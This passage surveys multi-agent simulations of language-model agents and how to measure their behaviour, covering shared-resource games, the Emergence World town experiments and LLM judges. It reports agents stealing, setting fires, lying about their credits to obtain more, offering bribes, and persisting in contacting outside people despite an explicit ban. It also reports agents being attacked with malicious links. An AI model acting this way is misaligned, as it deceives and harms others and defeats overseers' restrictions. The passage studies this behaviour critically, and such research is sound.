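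Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the ones they passed. With plenty of fish, the rate of survival without starvation rose to 75%, though the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed five agents, only 2.5% of runs with lawmaking succeeded. The agents often proposed expelling one of their number to reduce demand, but voted down nearly every proposal that named a specific agent.

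The wording of the choice affected these votes. In a controlled test, agents approved a law 8% of the time when its preview named the member it would immediately remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5%, because agents could redistribute the reserve instead of expelling anyone. Cooperation therefore depends on a group's rules and resources as well as its members.

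Better reasoning may not help either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, SanctSim, in which reasoning models more often took advantage of others' contributions and avoided paying to punish others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites further work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so cost nothing. In Rehm's fishery, however, extended reasoning under scarcity raised the rate of survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, always by reducing the number of members.

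### Cooperation when thinking uses up energy

In GovSim, agents can reason and talk for as long as they like without penalty. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), every token an agent generates reduces its chance of survival. Five agents, each running on a different small model, start with a supply of energy and can earn more by answering exam questions. Easy, medium and hard questions are worth 200, 500 and 800 units. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy is inactive until another agent donates some.

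The cost of each call to a model is

$$C = k \cdot T \cdot S^{\alpha}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $S$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $k$ is 0.015 and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. A model with nine billion parameters therefore pays 1.5 times as much per token as one with four billion. Each day, the agents recommend actions to one another and then choose independently whether to attempt a question, donate or do nothing.

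Hansen and colleagues compared agents that had to maximise their own energy with agents that had to maximise the group's total energy. Each condition had five runs of 30 days.

| Model | Days active, own energy | Days active, group energy | Donations as share of actions, group energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
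| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated when the goal was its own energy. With the group goal, the smaller models repeatedly revived the two larger ones, and two of the smaller models sometimes ran out of energy themselves. Hansen and colleagues describe this as self-sacrifice. But the agents had instructions to maximise the group's energy, and the donations don't seem to have served that goal. The agents were active for a combined total of about 112 days per run instead of 109, and on average none earned as much energy as it spent. The smaller models may have overestimated how much the larger ones would earn once revived, which would be a planning mistake rather than generosity.

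Communication had mixed effects here, unlike in GovSim. Without discussion, agents chose the same question about 21 times per run, compared with 13 when they pursued their own energy and 9 when they pursued the group's. But skipping discussion also saved tokens, and the larger models survived longer without it. Agents without memory chose more hard questions, perhaps because they had no record of earlier failures.

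In another variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all the runs, and only when pursuing its own energy. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, since sabotage also used up a turn the agent could have spent earning. An evaluator who counted only sabotage would have missed that agents pursuing their own energy more often recommended the same question to several others, who would then have to split the reward, and sometimes asked for donations.

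The experiment had only five runs per condition, and the results varied widely between them. All the models were small, and Hansen and colleagues warn that different prompts could change the behaviour considerably.

### Games that models have read about

The prisoner's dilemma and the overfished lake appear in many textbooks, so a model may recognise such a game and repeat the usual answer. Its play then reflects its training data and doesn't show how it would treat a partner in an unfamiliar situation.

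Models can recognise a game without seeing its name. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o inferred from a description that it was playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers flipped the rewards, its rate of defection (the equivalent of grabbing) rose from 0 to 70% when it answered directly, but only to 35% when it reasoned first. Its reasoning still included parts of the usual payoffs, such as the defector going free. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result shows that reasoning can make a model rely more on its memory of a game.

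Researchers can test for recall by changing the story and the payoffs separately.

| Version | If the model recalls the usual answer | If the model works from the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual story, usual payoffs | It plays as the textbook describes | It may play the same way |
| New story, usual payoffs | It may not recognise the game, and its play may change | Its play stays the same |
| Usual story, new payoffs | Its play stays the same | Its play changes |

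*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) sets out tests of this kind. One uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing if the responder rejects, but in the altered version the responder gets 40 points. An offer of 37 separates the two explanations, because accepting it makes sense in the usual game but rejecting it earns three more points in the altered one. The same model plays both roles and might never make such an offer, so the researchers also present a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points.

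Researchers can go beyond giving a familiar game a new story and disguise it with neutral labels. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma prompt that names the game and gives its equilibrium. For comparison, it includes games with random payoffs that are titled "Two-Player Decision Task" and have actions called Circle and Square. These labels make it harder for a model to recall the game, but they also remove the social meaning that words like "share" and "betray" would have in a realistic simulation.

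Models respond to payoffs to some extent. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models were more selfish on average in a harsher version of the prisoner's dilemma and more cooperative in a milder one. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that most models moved further from textbook strategies as the stakes grew. This counts against simple recitation. But multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change which strategy earns the most, so the shift isn't evidence of careful calculation either.

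*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that models reason about these games. In its tournaments, models adapted to new opponents, played in distinct styles and gave explanations that fitted their opponents' behaviour, and their success depended on the other players in the population. The adaptation is the strongest of this evidence. Distinct styles could also come from differences in training, and a model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice.

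Changing the story can change how agents behave, even when the mathematics stays the same. Curvo and colleagues reversed the fishery scenario, so that five housemates had to remove rubbish before the house became unlivable. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. Of the 11 models they tested in both, three always lasted 12 months in the fishery, but eight did so in the house. Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from human habits of sharing chores. In a small test, giving the instructions in Japanese made little difference.

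An evaluator cannot treat either score as the model's general level of cooperation. A test meant to predict how the model would behave among housemates should capture its associations with housework, but predicting its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation requires results from several stories with the same payoffs. The Concordia contest only partly met this need. Its final scenarios were new to the entrants, but the reality show still included the prisoner's dilemma and other classic games that were very probably in Gemma's training data.

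## What changes when the world keeps running

If a simulation stops at closing time on Monday, it records only that a shop assistant took sixty pounds from the till and can now pay the rent. In a longer simulation, the owner might count the till on Tuesday and mention the shortage to a colleague. By Thursday the assistant could be short of money again, but now the colleague is watching the till. If the owner dismisses the assistant on Friday, the simulation continues without them.

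Every choice in this story depends on the consequences of earlier ones. The characters have more to remember, less money and less trust in one another, and the dismissal is final. A world whose state and history carry over is called a persistent environment. A researcher who ran the week as five separate tests, resetting the world each night, would see none of these effects.

### A town where energy costs money

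Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World to study such effects over weeks. Each world is a town with more than 40 locations, ten agents, New York's weather, real news and internet access. The agents act only through more than 120 tools, which are commands for things like sending a message, paying another agent or setting fire to a building. Many tools work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to go to the town hall to vote.

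Agents have three kinds of memory. The software records events, actions and conversations automatically. Each agent also writes a diary and keeps a list of relationships, where it can give other agents labels such as collaborator or rival. The prompt for each turn includes stored memories and sorts relationships under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions", so a quarrel can affect what an agent does days later.

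Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy runs out. Recharging costs credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more at regular meetings, where agents present their recent work and vote on who deserves a grant, so survival depends partly on reputation. An agent can also ask another for credits or steal them.

Any agent can propose a law, which passes if 70% of agents support it. A language model acting as the town's administrator then carries it out by changing the constitution, adding a tool, or creating or removing an agent.

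Some of the instructions encourage what the rules forbid. Agents have to maintain their "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others as ways to do this, then states that physical violence is criminal. The job descriptions are less harmless than the titles sound. The conflict mediator has to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist is told to take what it can. The arson tool is reserved, according to its description, for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

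All the worlds had the same instructions, so the wording alone cannot explain why they turned out differently. But models may differ in how readily they adopt the role a description suggests, which could explain some of the differences in crime.

### Five towns

Four of the worlds each had ten agents running on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table shows one run of each world. The crime totals come from Akkil and colleagues' blog post announcing the results. The paper defines crimes as successful punches, thefts and arson. The proposal counts for Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from Gizmodo's *Researchers put AI models in charge of a simulated society*.

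| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 proposals, 55–85% of votes in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | A few proposals, most votes in favour | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes | 0 |
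| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any world, only about 55% in favour | 15 |

The worlds differed in the kinds of crime committed as well as the number. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report, reports that 106 of the crimes in the Grok world were assaults, 71 were thefts and only 6 were arson. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that the Gemini agents set 111 fires and had 507 physical conflicts.

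Akkil and colleagues describe the Claude world's 98% approval rate as a rubber stamp, but the voting rule may have produced much of that rate. The proposer counts as a vote in favour, so a proposal passes automatically once six other agents support it. If voting then closes, three agents who might have objected never get to vote. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal, so few votes can have come after a proposal had enough support.

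The paper also argues that agent societies settle into a small number of distinct states, such as stable government or collapse. The researchers assigned these labels themselves and did not apply them consistently. They define collapse as fewer than half the original agents still operating before the end. Grok's world, GPT-5-mini's world and the mixed world all meet this definition, but the researchers labelled only Grok's a collapse. Five runs are also too few to show that outcomes cluster.

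Akkil and colleagues warn against ranking the models. They ran each configuration several times and report that the overall outcomes were consistent, but they published detailed figures for only one representative run of each. They also chose cheaper versions of the models, and the Grok version did not reason before acting, so more capable models from the same companies might behave differently.

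Press reports ranked the models anyway. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest without mentioning the single runs or the cheaper versions. *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, described Claude and Gemini as having both "maintained order", even though Gemini's world had the most crimes.

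### How soon the differences appeared

Some failures took days to appear and others took hours. Akkil and colleagues used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all 70,489 actions in the five worlds for violations, including lies. The judge's totals are too high because it counted failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, but they give a rough timeline. The table shows the running total of flagged actions by the end of each of four dates. The published counts span 17 calendar dates, slightly more than the stated 15 days.

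| World | 29 March (first date) | 31 March | 6 April | 14 April (last date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 14 | 90 | 399 | 1,018 |
| Grok | 51 | 244 | Ended at 414 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 12 | Ended at 23 | – |
| Mixed | 5 | 30 | 205 | 600 |

A one-day test would have shown that the Grok world was violent. The first recorded punch came within hours, when Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, hit Anchor, the conflict mediator, who hit back at once. By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations. This early violence does not fit the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

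The Claude world is a better argument for long runs, because all 29 of the judge's flags there came after the first nine days. GPT-5-mini's agents also looked harmless at first, and it took a week for all of them to die.

An agent can fail late in a run without having changed. A failure that occurs once in several thousand actions will usually appear late even if its probability is constant. An agent may also meet its first serious temptation or provocation on the tenth day and react as it would have on the first. To show drift, a researcher has to find that the agent would behave differently in the same situation later.

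Some effects of a long run come from errors in the simulation itself. In the mixed world, the surviving agents passed a proposal to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The agents still spent several days preparing a welcome protocol and wrote Lux a letter. An audit later counted an agent's reference to Lux as misinformation, though the agent may only have been relying on the town hall's record.

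Long runs also give agents time to build on earlier work. On the twelfth day of the mixed world, the Claude agent Lovely published a statistical analysis of other agents' behaviour. It cited four earlier papers written in the town, including one by Kade, the other Claude agent. Lovely also laid 47 bricks for a monument to agents who had died. Akkil and colleagues treat this as evidence of constructive behaviour that short tests miss, though they do not rely on Lovely's numerical claims.

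### Lies in the world without crimes

The crime count covers only acts that have their own tool, such as stealing credits. It misses lies told in ordinary messages, so Akkil and colleagues checked the judge's deception flags separately against the record of credits, votes and actions. The typical lie was a false claim to have no credits. An agent told several others that it would shut down unless someone sent it a credit, when the record showed that it had some.

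| World | Verified deception | False flags | Impossible to check | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 in experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |

The world with no crimes therefore had the most verified deception, which a crime count alone would not show. The 11 extra cases came from two experiments in which Claude agents agreed to spread false claims and study the reaction. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether these cases should count.

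The size of Claude's lead is less certain. A lie told to five agents counts five times, and the 29 flags come from only about six episodes. The Claude world also ran nearly four times as long as Grok's, with 18 verified cases in 15 days (1.2 a day) compared with Grok's four in about four days (1.0 a day). This crude comparison ignores how many actions the agents took, but it suggests that agents in the two worlds may have been similarly dishonest.

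The judge was much less reliable outside the Claude world. In the mixed, Gemini and Grok worlds, 21 of its 52 flags held up when checked, 14 were wrong, and the other 17 could not be settled from the records. Some of the wrong flags were on accurate reports of crimes. One Gemini agent correctly complained that Anchor's colleague Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, but the judge classified the complaint as a fabrication.

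The judge also missed things, so the verified totals are minimum figures. It received 50 actions at a time, with long entries cut to 300 characters, and when a request failed, the software recorded all 50 as innocent. The judge belongs to the same family as the model in the Gemini world, which might have made it more lenient there.

Promises were also poor evidence of what agents did. The Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five worlds, the records confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes. In one of the two trades, the recipient refunded the payment.

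### Four models in one town

The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. The paper counts 237 explicit violations there. The table compares the share of actions that were violations in this world with the share in each model's own world.

| Model | Violations in the mixed world | Rate in the mixed world | Rate in its own world |
|---|---|---|---|
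| Gemini 3 Flash | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

The blog post gives 352 crimes for the same world, and neither text explains the difference. The paper's table apparently counts at least some intimidation, which the paper's definition of a crime excludes. Counting it should make the paper's total higher than the blog's, so it cannot explain why the paper's total is lower. The two totals may come from different runs or cover different periods.

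Other figures conflict as well. The paper's table lists 28 arsons by Flora, a Gemini agent, but an appendix lists 56, one more than the table shows for the entire town. For the Grok world, Moneywise, a personal-finance site, reports 204 crimes instead of 183. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the discrepancies are too small to reverse the main pattern in the mixed world.

Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. Flora broke a rule in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1%, and Anchor, the third Gemini agent, in 0.6%. All three ran on the same model in the same town, so neither the model nor the population can explain the difference, but their roles, memories and relationships differed. Flora and Mira were partners, according to Avaz, so their violations may not have been independent.

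The violations in the mixed world eventually levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint. But in the blog post, Akkil and colleagues note that the count levelled off when seven agents died and could no longer commit crimes. One of the deaths followed a vote in which Mira supported its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Whatever led the model to produce that vote, it permanently removed one of the two main offenders, so we can infer little about the survivors' behaviour from the lower crime rate afterwards.

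### What the Claude agents did

The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, attracted the most attention. In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues write that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when placed with agents running on other models, and suggest that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) says the Claude agents "picked up the local habits".

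The log records 3 violations in 8,168 actions by Kade and Lovely, all from a single incident. Flora had been setting fire to buildings since the fourth day, and by the tenth it had burned the library twice and Kade's home. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely committed none.

Akkil and colleagues present the incident as an example of normative drift, in which the behaviour of surrounding agents changes how well an agent follows rules. *Drift* suggests a gradual change, and *habit* suggests repetition, but Kade retaliated against the agent that had burned its home and did not start robbing its neighbours in general. A person might retaliate in the same way without adopting the arsonist's norms.

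The clean record in the Claude-only world does not show whether Kade already had a tendency to retaliate or drifted into it, because no agent there burned buildings and Kade never faced the same provocation. Researchers could test this by adding one scripted arsonist to a Claude-only world. If Kade retaliated after the first fire, the tendency would have been there from the start. If it retaliated only after living among other offenders for some time, drift would be more plausible.

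Words like *norm* make it easy to skip this step. *Agentic Large Language Models* sets readers the goal of critically evaluating claims that borrow concepts from human life, such as self-organisation and collective intelligence. Calling the incident a change in norms assumes a cause that nobody has tested.

### From a small rate to a large risk

Three violations in 8,168 actions is about one in 2,700, which sounds negligible. But an agent that runs continuously takes a very large number of actions. If every action has the same probability $p$ of being a violation, and no action affects any other, the probability of at least one violation in $n$ actions is

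$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the probability that all $n$ actions follow the rules. With $p = 3/8168$, the results are as follows.

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 97% |

An agent could therefore pass a 100-action test almost every time and still be very likely to break a rule during a long deployment. The same applies to many agents that each run briefly. Ten agents taking 1,000 actions each have the same 97% chance of producing at least one violation between them.

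The calculation assumes that each action is independent, which is wrong because Kade's three violations were part of one quarrel on one day. If the quarrel counts as a single event, its rate is 1 in 8,168 actions, and the chance of such an event within 1,000 actions is about 12% instead of 31%. The average number of violations is the same in both calculations, but in the second they are concentrated in fewer runs, and a run with one violation probably has several.

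Memory is one reason for this clustering. Kade's threat listed Flora's earlier fires, so the model evidently had a record of them. The probability of a theft at that moment depended on ten days of history, so averaging over thousands of uneventful actions cannot reveal it. The average would be just as misleading for an agent whose neighbours burn its home every week.

Retaliation is another. Suppose, as an illustration, that each offence provokes $r$ further offences on average, and that each of those provokes $r$ more. The expected number of offences that follow from a single unprovoked one, counting the first, is

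$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. If $r$ is 0.5, one unprovoked offence leads to two in total. If $r$ is 0.9, it leads to ten. When $r$ reaches 1 or more, the chain can keep growing until something else stops it, such as the deaths of the agents. Two models that start trouble equally often can therefore produce very different amounts of crime.

The Grok agents' violation rate may have fallen from 4.6% to 0.4% in the mixed world because the other side in a quarrel did not retaliate, so quarrels ended sooner. In the Grok world, within 90 minutes of the first punch between Blackbox and Anchor, Flora had threatened and robbed Anchor, and Anchor had threatened Flora in return. In the mixed world, Blackbox still ran on Grok and committed nine of the ten Grok violations, but Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only three violations in the whole run. Counting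 how many offences were responses to earlier ones would test this explanation.

Akkil and colleagues also suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained the Grok agents, but elsewhere they say the Claude agents in the same town lived among a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, because eight of the ten agents committed only 21 violations between them. But it weakens the other half of the argument, because if most of Kade's neighbours followed the rules, copying the majority would not have led Kade to steal.

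### Whether safety belongs to the model or the population

In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues claim that safety is an "ecosystem property" and not a static property of a model. They are more moderate in the paper, where they treat an agent's alignment as partly dependent on the population around it and argue that the unit of safety analysis should be the deployed system, including the agents, their environment and the feedback between them.

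The moderate version has good support. Grok's violation rate in its own world would have predicted its rate in the mixed world very poorly. The shared fishery also supports this version, since GPT-4o-mini's success there depended on its partners. Curvo and colleagues also used a better design, replacing one agent at a time. A company that tests an agent only among copies of that agent cannot assume that the result will hold among other companies' agents.

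The results do not support the stronger claim. Gemini had the highest violation rate both in its own world and in the mixed one, and Claude had the lowest in both. Gemini's rate fell by only about a fifth between the two. The paper concludes that violation rates follow the model rather than the agent's role, and cites Kade, who broke rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. But those figures come from different towns, so Kade's neighbours changed along with the model.

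In the mixed world, each model also had only two or three of the ten roles, and the models never swapped roles. Gemini played the resource strategist, whose description suggests using resources to "destabilize rivals", and Claude played the community anchor, who preserves traditions. To separate the effects of model, role and neighbours, an experiment would need to move the models between roles and change the neighbours one at a time.

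Akkil and colleagues also cite a proof that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt of limited length can bring it out. This implies that training alone cannot guarantee safety against someone who is free to choose the prompt, but not that ordinary neighbours will find such a prompt or that a model becomes less safe over time.

The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, goes further and claims, according to Verdict, that "no amount of model-level guardrails" will stop such systems from becoming unpredictable over time. He recommends a separate layer of formal verification, in which software mathematically checks what an agent is allowed to do. His company builds autonomous agents for businesses, so it has an interest in how they are controlled.

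Such a check could have blocked the thefts and fires, but not the lies in the Claude world, where agents claimed in ordinary messages that they had no credits. Preventing those lies would require something else, such as a public record of exact balances. Akkil and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection, including training, limits on what agents can do, oversight within the population and outside monitoring.

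### A second run with newer models

Emergence AI began another experiment on 29 June 2026 and released the results in September. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the experiment had eight worlds, seven with one model each and one with a mixture. All eight started with the same ten character profiles. The newer models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The software permanently deleted any agent that spent 24 hours without energy.

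In the second experiment, the Grok world again ended on the fourth day, according to the business publication Inc. Russia. This makes the first collapse look less like an accident of one run, but it is not independent confirmation because the same company ran both experiments. The second experiment also introduced several attacks on the agents, so differences from the first cannot be attributed to the newer models alone.

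Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to remove a fellow agent. A mistaken belief can do lasting damage in a persistent world, because the vote stands even if the agents later discover the truth. According to Inc. Russia, a forged notice in the Gemini world about a plan to shut down the town led to a new law within 78 minutes, and more constitutional changes followed over the next five days.

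Memory also prolonged the effects of the attacks. On the fourth day, the researchers began sending agents messages that linked to malicious instructions. Agents in all seven surviving worlds recognised the danger and warned others, but some still used the material or saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the link again almost two days after the attack had ended. The agents would have scored well on a test that measured only whether they could recognise a malicious message.

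Goals could persist in a similar way. Agents in the Claude world decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation, and four people replied. The researchers imposed four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' instructions, but the agents kept pursuing the goal. By then, it had presumably spread through their memories and messages, which a new instruction would not erase. Clearing some agents' memories and leaving others intact would show how much of the persistence came from memory.

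The agents' writing changed too. The GPT-5.5 agents shortened their messages and dropped much of the grammar, while the Gemini agents became wordy and used more jargon, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report. Nitta sees this as clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. A simpler possibility is that agents' earlier messages become part of later prompts, so a turn of phrase can spread and become more extreme without any intention to hide its meaning. Either way, the log becomes harder to score as the run goes on, especially for a judge that sees only a short stretch at a time.

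## How a simulation run becomes a measurement

After a simulated week, the shop's log may contain thousands of entries but no score. Before claiming that one model is more honest than another, a researcher has to choose an outcome to measure, find it in the log, combine results from different agents and runs, and show that the model caused the difference.

### Choosing an outcome

In an invented example, two models each play the shop assistant for a week. Model A takes sixty pounds on Monday, admits it on Tuesday and never pays it back. Model B takes twenty pounds on each of three days, denies it twice, and returns all the money on Friday.

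| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money missing on Friday night | £60 | £0 | B |
| Number of thefts | 1 | 3 | A |
| Lies to the owner | 0 | 2 | A |

The final state is easy to check, but it leaves out anything an agent did and then undid. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, makes the same criticism of benchmarks that score only the final state. A count of thefts includes the ones that Model B repaid, but treats a theft of one pound the same as a theft of a thousand. Only the third outcome covers what the assistants said, but it requires someone to decide what counts as a lie.

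Totals and rates can also lead to different conclusions. Emergence World's Gemini agents committed far more crimes than its Grok agents, but they survived nearly four times as long, so both worlds averaged about 46 crimes a day.

Akkil and colleagues scored their worlds on eleven sets of indicators, and the worlds' ranking changed from one set to the next. The mixed world lost seven of its ten agents, yet it ranked first for exploring buildings, the range of tools its agents used and the amount they published. The Claude world did best on crime but worst on deception. With so many indicators, a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can make more than one world look best, so it is safer to choose the main outcome before the run.

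Deaths can also distort an outcome. Akkil and colleagues measured wealth inequality only among surviving agents, and there were three survivors in the mixed world and none in two others. Agents need credits to recharge, so those that died were probably often poor, and leaving them out could make a town look more equal.

### Finding the outcome in the log

Ordinary code can count thefts or compare a claim about money with the recorded balance. It gives the same answer every time, but it finds only what its rules cover. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a rule checker caught every instance of four types of fault in a simulated customer-support desk but missed the other two types entirely, because no rule covered them. Rules can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compares automatic scores with expert judgements of over 1,300 attempts at web tasks, found that rule-based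 checks rejected many valid attempts.

Researchers usually need an LLM judge to flag lies, threats and broken promises. The judge's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. In this invented log of 1,000 messages, 20 are lies.

| | Lies | Honest messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 956 | 960 |

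The judge's precision is 16 ÷ 40, or 40%, and its recall is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. It reports 40 lies, twice the true number. It classifies 97.2% of the messages correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 98%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge detects something rare.

Mohammadi could measure both kinds of error exactly. The study began with support cases that a script had handled correctly, then inserted one fault into a copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model.

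When it saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 5% of real cases were faulty, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Many of the faults did not change the reply, and it flagged those runs exactly as often as their clean originals, so its correct flags on them came from a tendency to flag that kind of case whether or not it contained a fault.

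The same model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones, but caught only 18% of the cases where the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. With the same instructions, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every clean run, so its flags could not be used to tell the two apart.

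Judges tend to be more reliable when the evidence is concrete. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge made no errors about taps and swipes but was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on questions of meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures, and found accuracies from 76.4% to 90.9%. The paper warns that misclassifying even 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change the ranking of agents. A judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was a good predictor of how well it ranked agents, but precision alone did not predict this.

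The human labels are also imperfect. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model agreed with two people's labels of agents' errors slightly more often (88.0%) than the two people agreed with each other (86.8%).

A judge's error rate may also depend on log length, which matters for worlds that run for days. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. They did not repeat the analysis and caution that length may not be the only cause, since longer runs probably differ in other ways.

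Such a drop can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge recognises 85% of successes in short runs and 35% in long ones, and never marks a failure as a success. If Model A has short runs and succeeds in 40% of its tasks, its measured success rate is 34%. If Model B has long runs and succeeds in 60%, its measured rate is 21%.

Evaluators sometimes correct for a judge's errors by measuring its error rates once and adjusting every agent's score in the same way. In a partly synthetic test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this method never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Its largest average error for any agent was 24.5 percentage points. Correcting the judge's verdicts with human labels for a random sample of runs reduced the largest average error to under 0.3 points.

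Having the same judge assess a run several times is a poorer remedy. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts and found no measurable improvement. Ameur and colleagues explain that voting can even do harm, because if a judge is usually wrong about a certain kind of run, its majority verdict will be wrong more often than a single verdict.

To measure recall, people also have to read a sample of the entries that the judge did not flag. To save labour, the annotators in *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, reviewed only runs with at least one flag, so the data are better suited to measuring precision. The audit of deception in Emergence World had the same limitation.

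Even an accurate judge is useless if the score doesn't depend on its findings. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent. In 100 conversations, the automated quality check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the check's judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's scores or notes.

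### Counting worlds instead of agents

Suppose researchers simulate the same town five times, with ten agents in each run, and count each agent's thefts. The fifty counts are not fifty independent observations, because one event can affect every agent in a run. For example, a fire might start a feud that leads all ten agents to steal more.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect,

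$$D = 1 + (m - 1)r,$$

where $m$ is the number of agents per world and $r$ is the correlation between the outcomes of agents in the same world. If $r$ is 0, agents in the same world are no more alike than agents in different worlds. If $r$ is 1, all agents in a world have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of agents by $D$ gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same information about the average.

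With ten agents per world and $r = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. The fifty agents therefore provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

| Worlds | Agents per world | $r$ | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 26 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 17 |

When $r$ is 0.5, putting a hundred times as many agents in each world barely increases the information, while spreading the original fifty agents over ten worlds nearly doubles it. If the outcome describes the whole world, such as whether the town collapses, each run provides one observation, however many agents live there.

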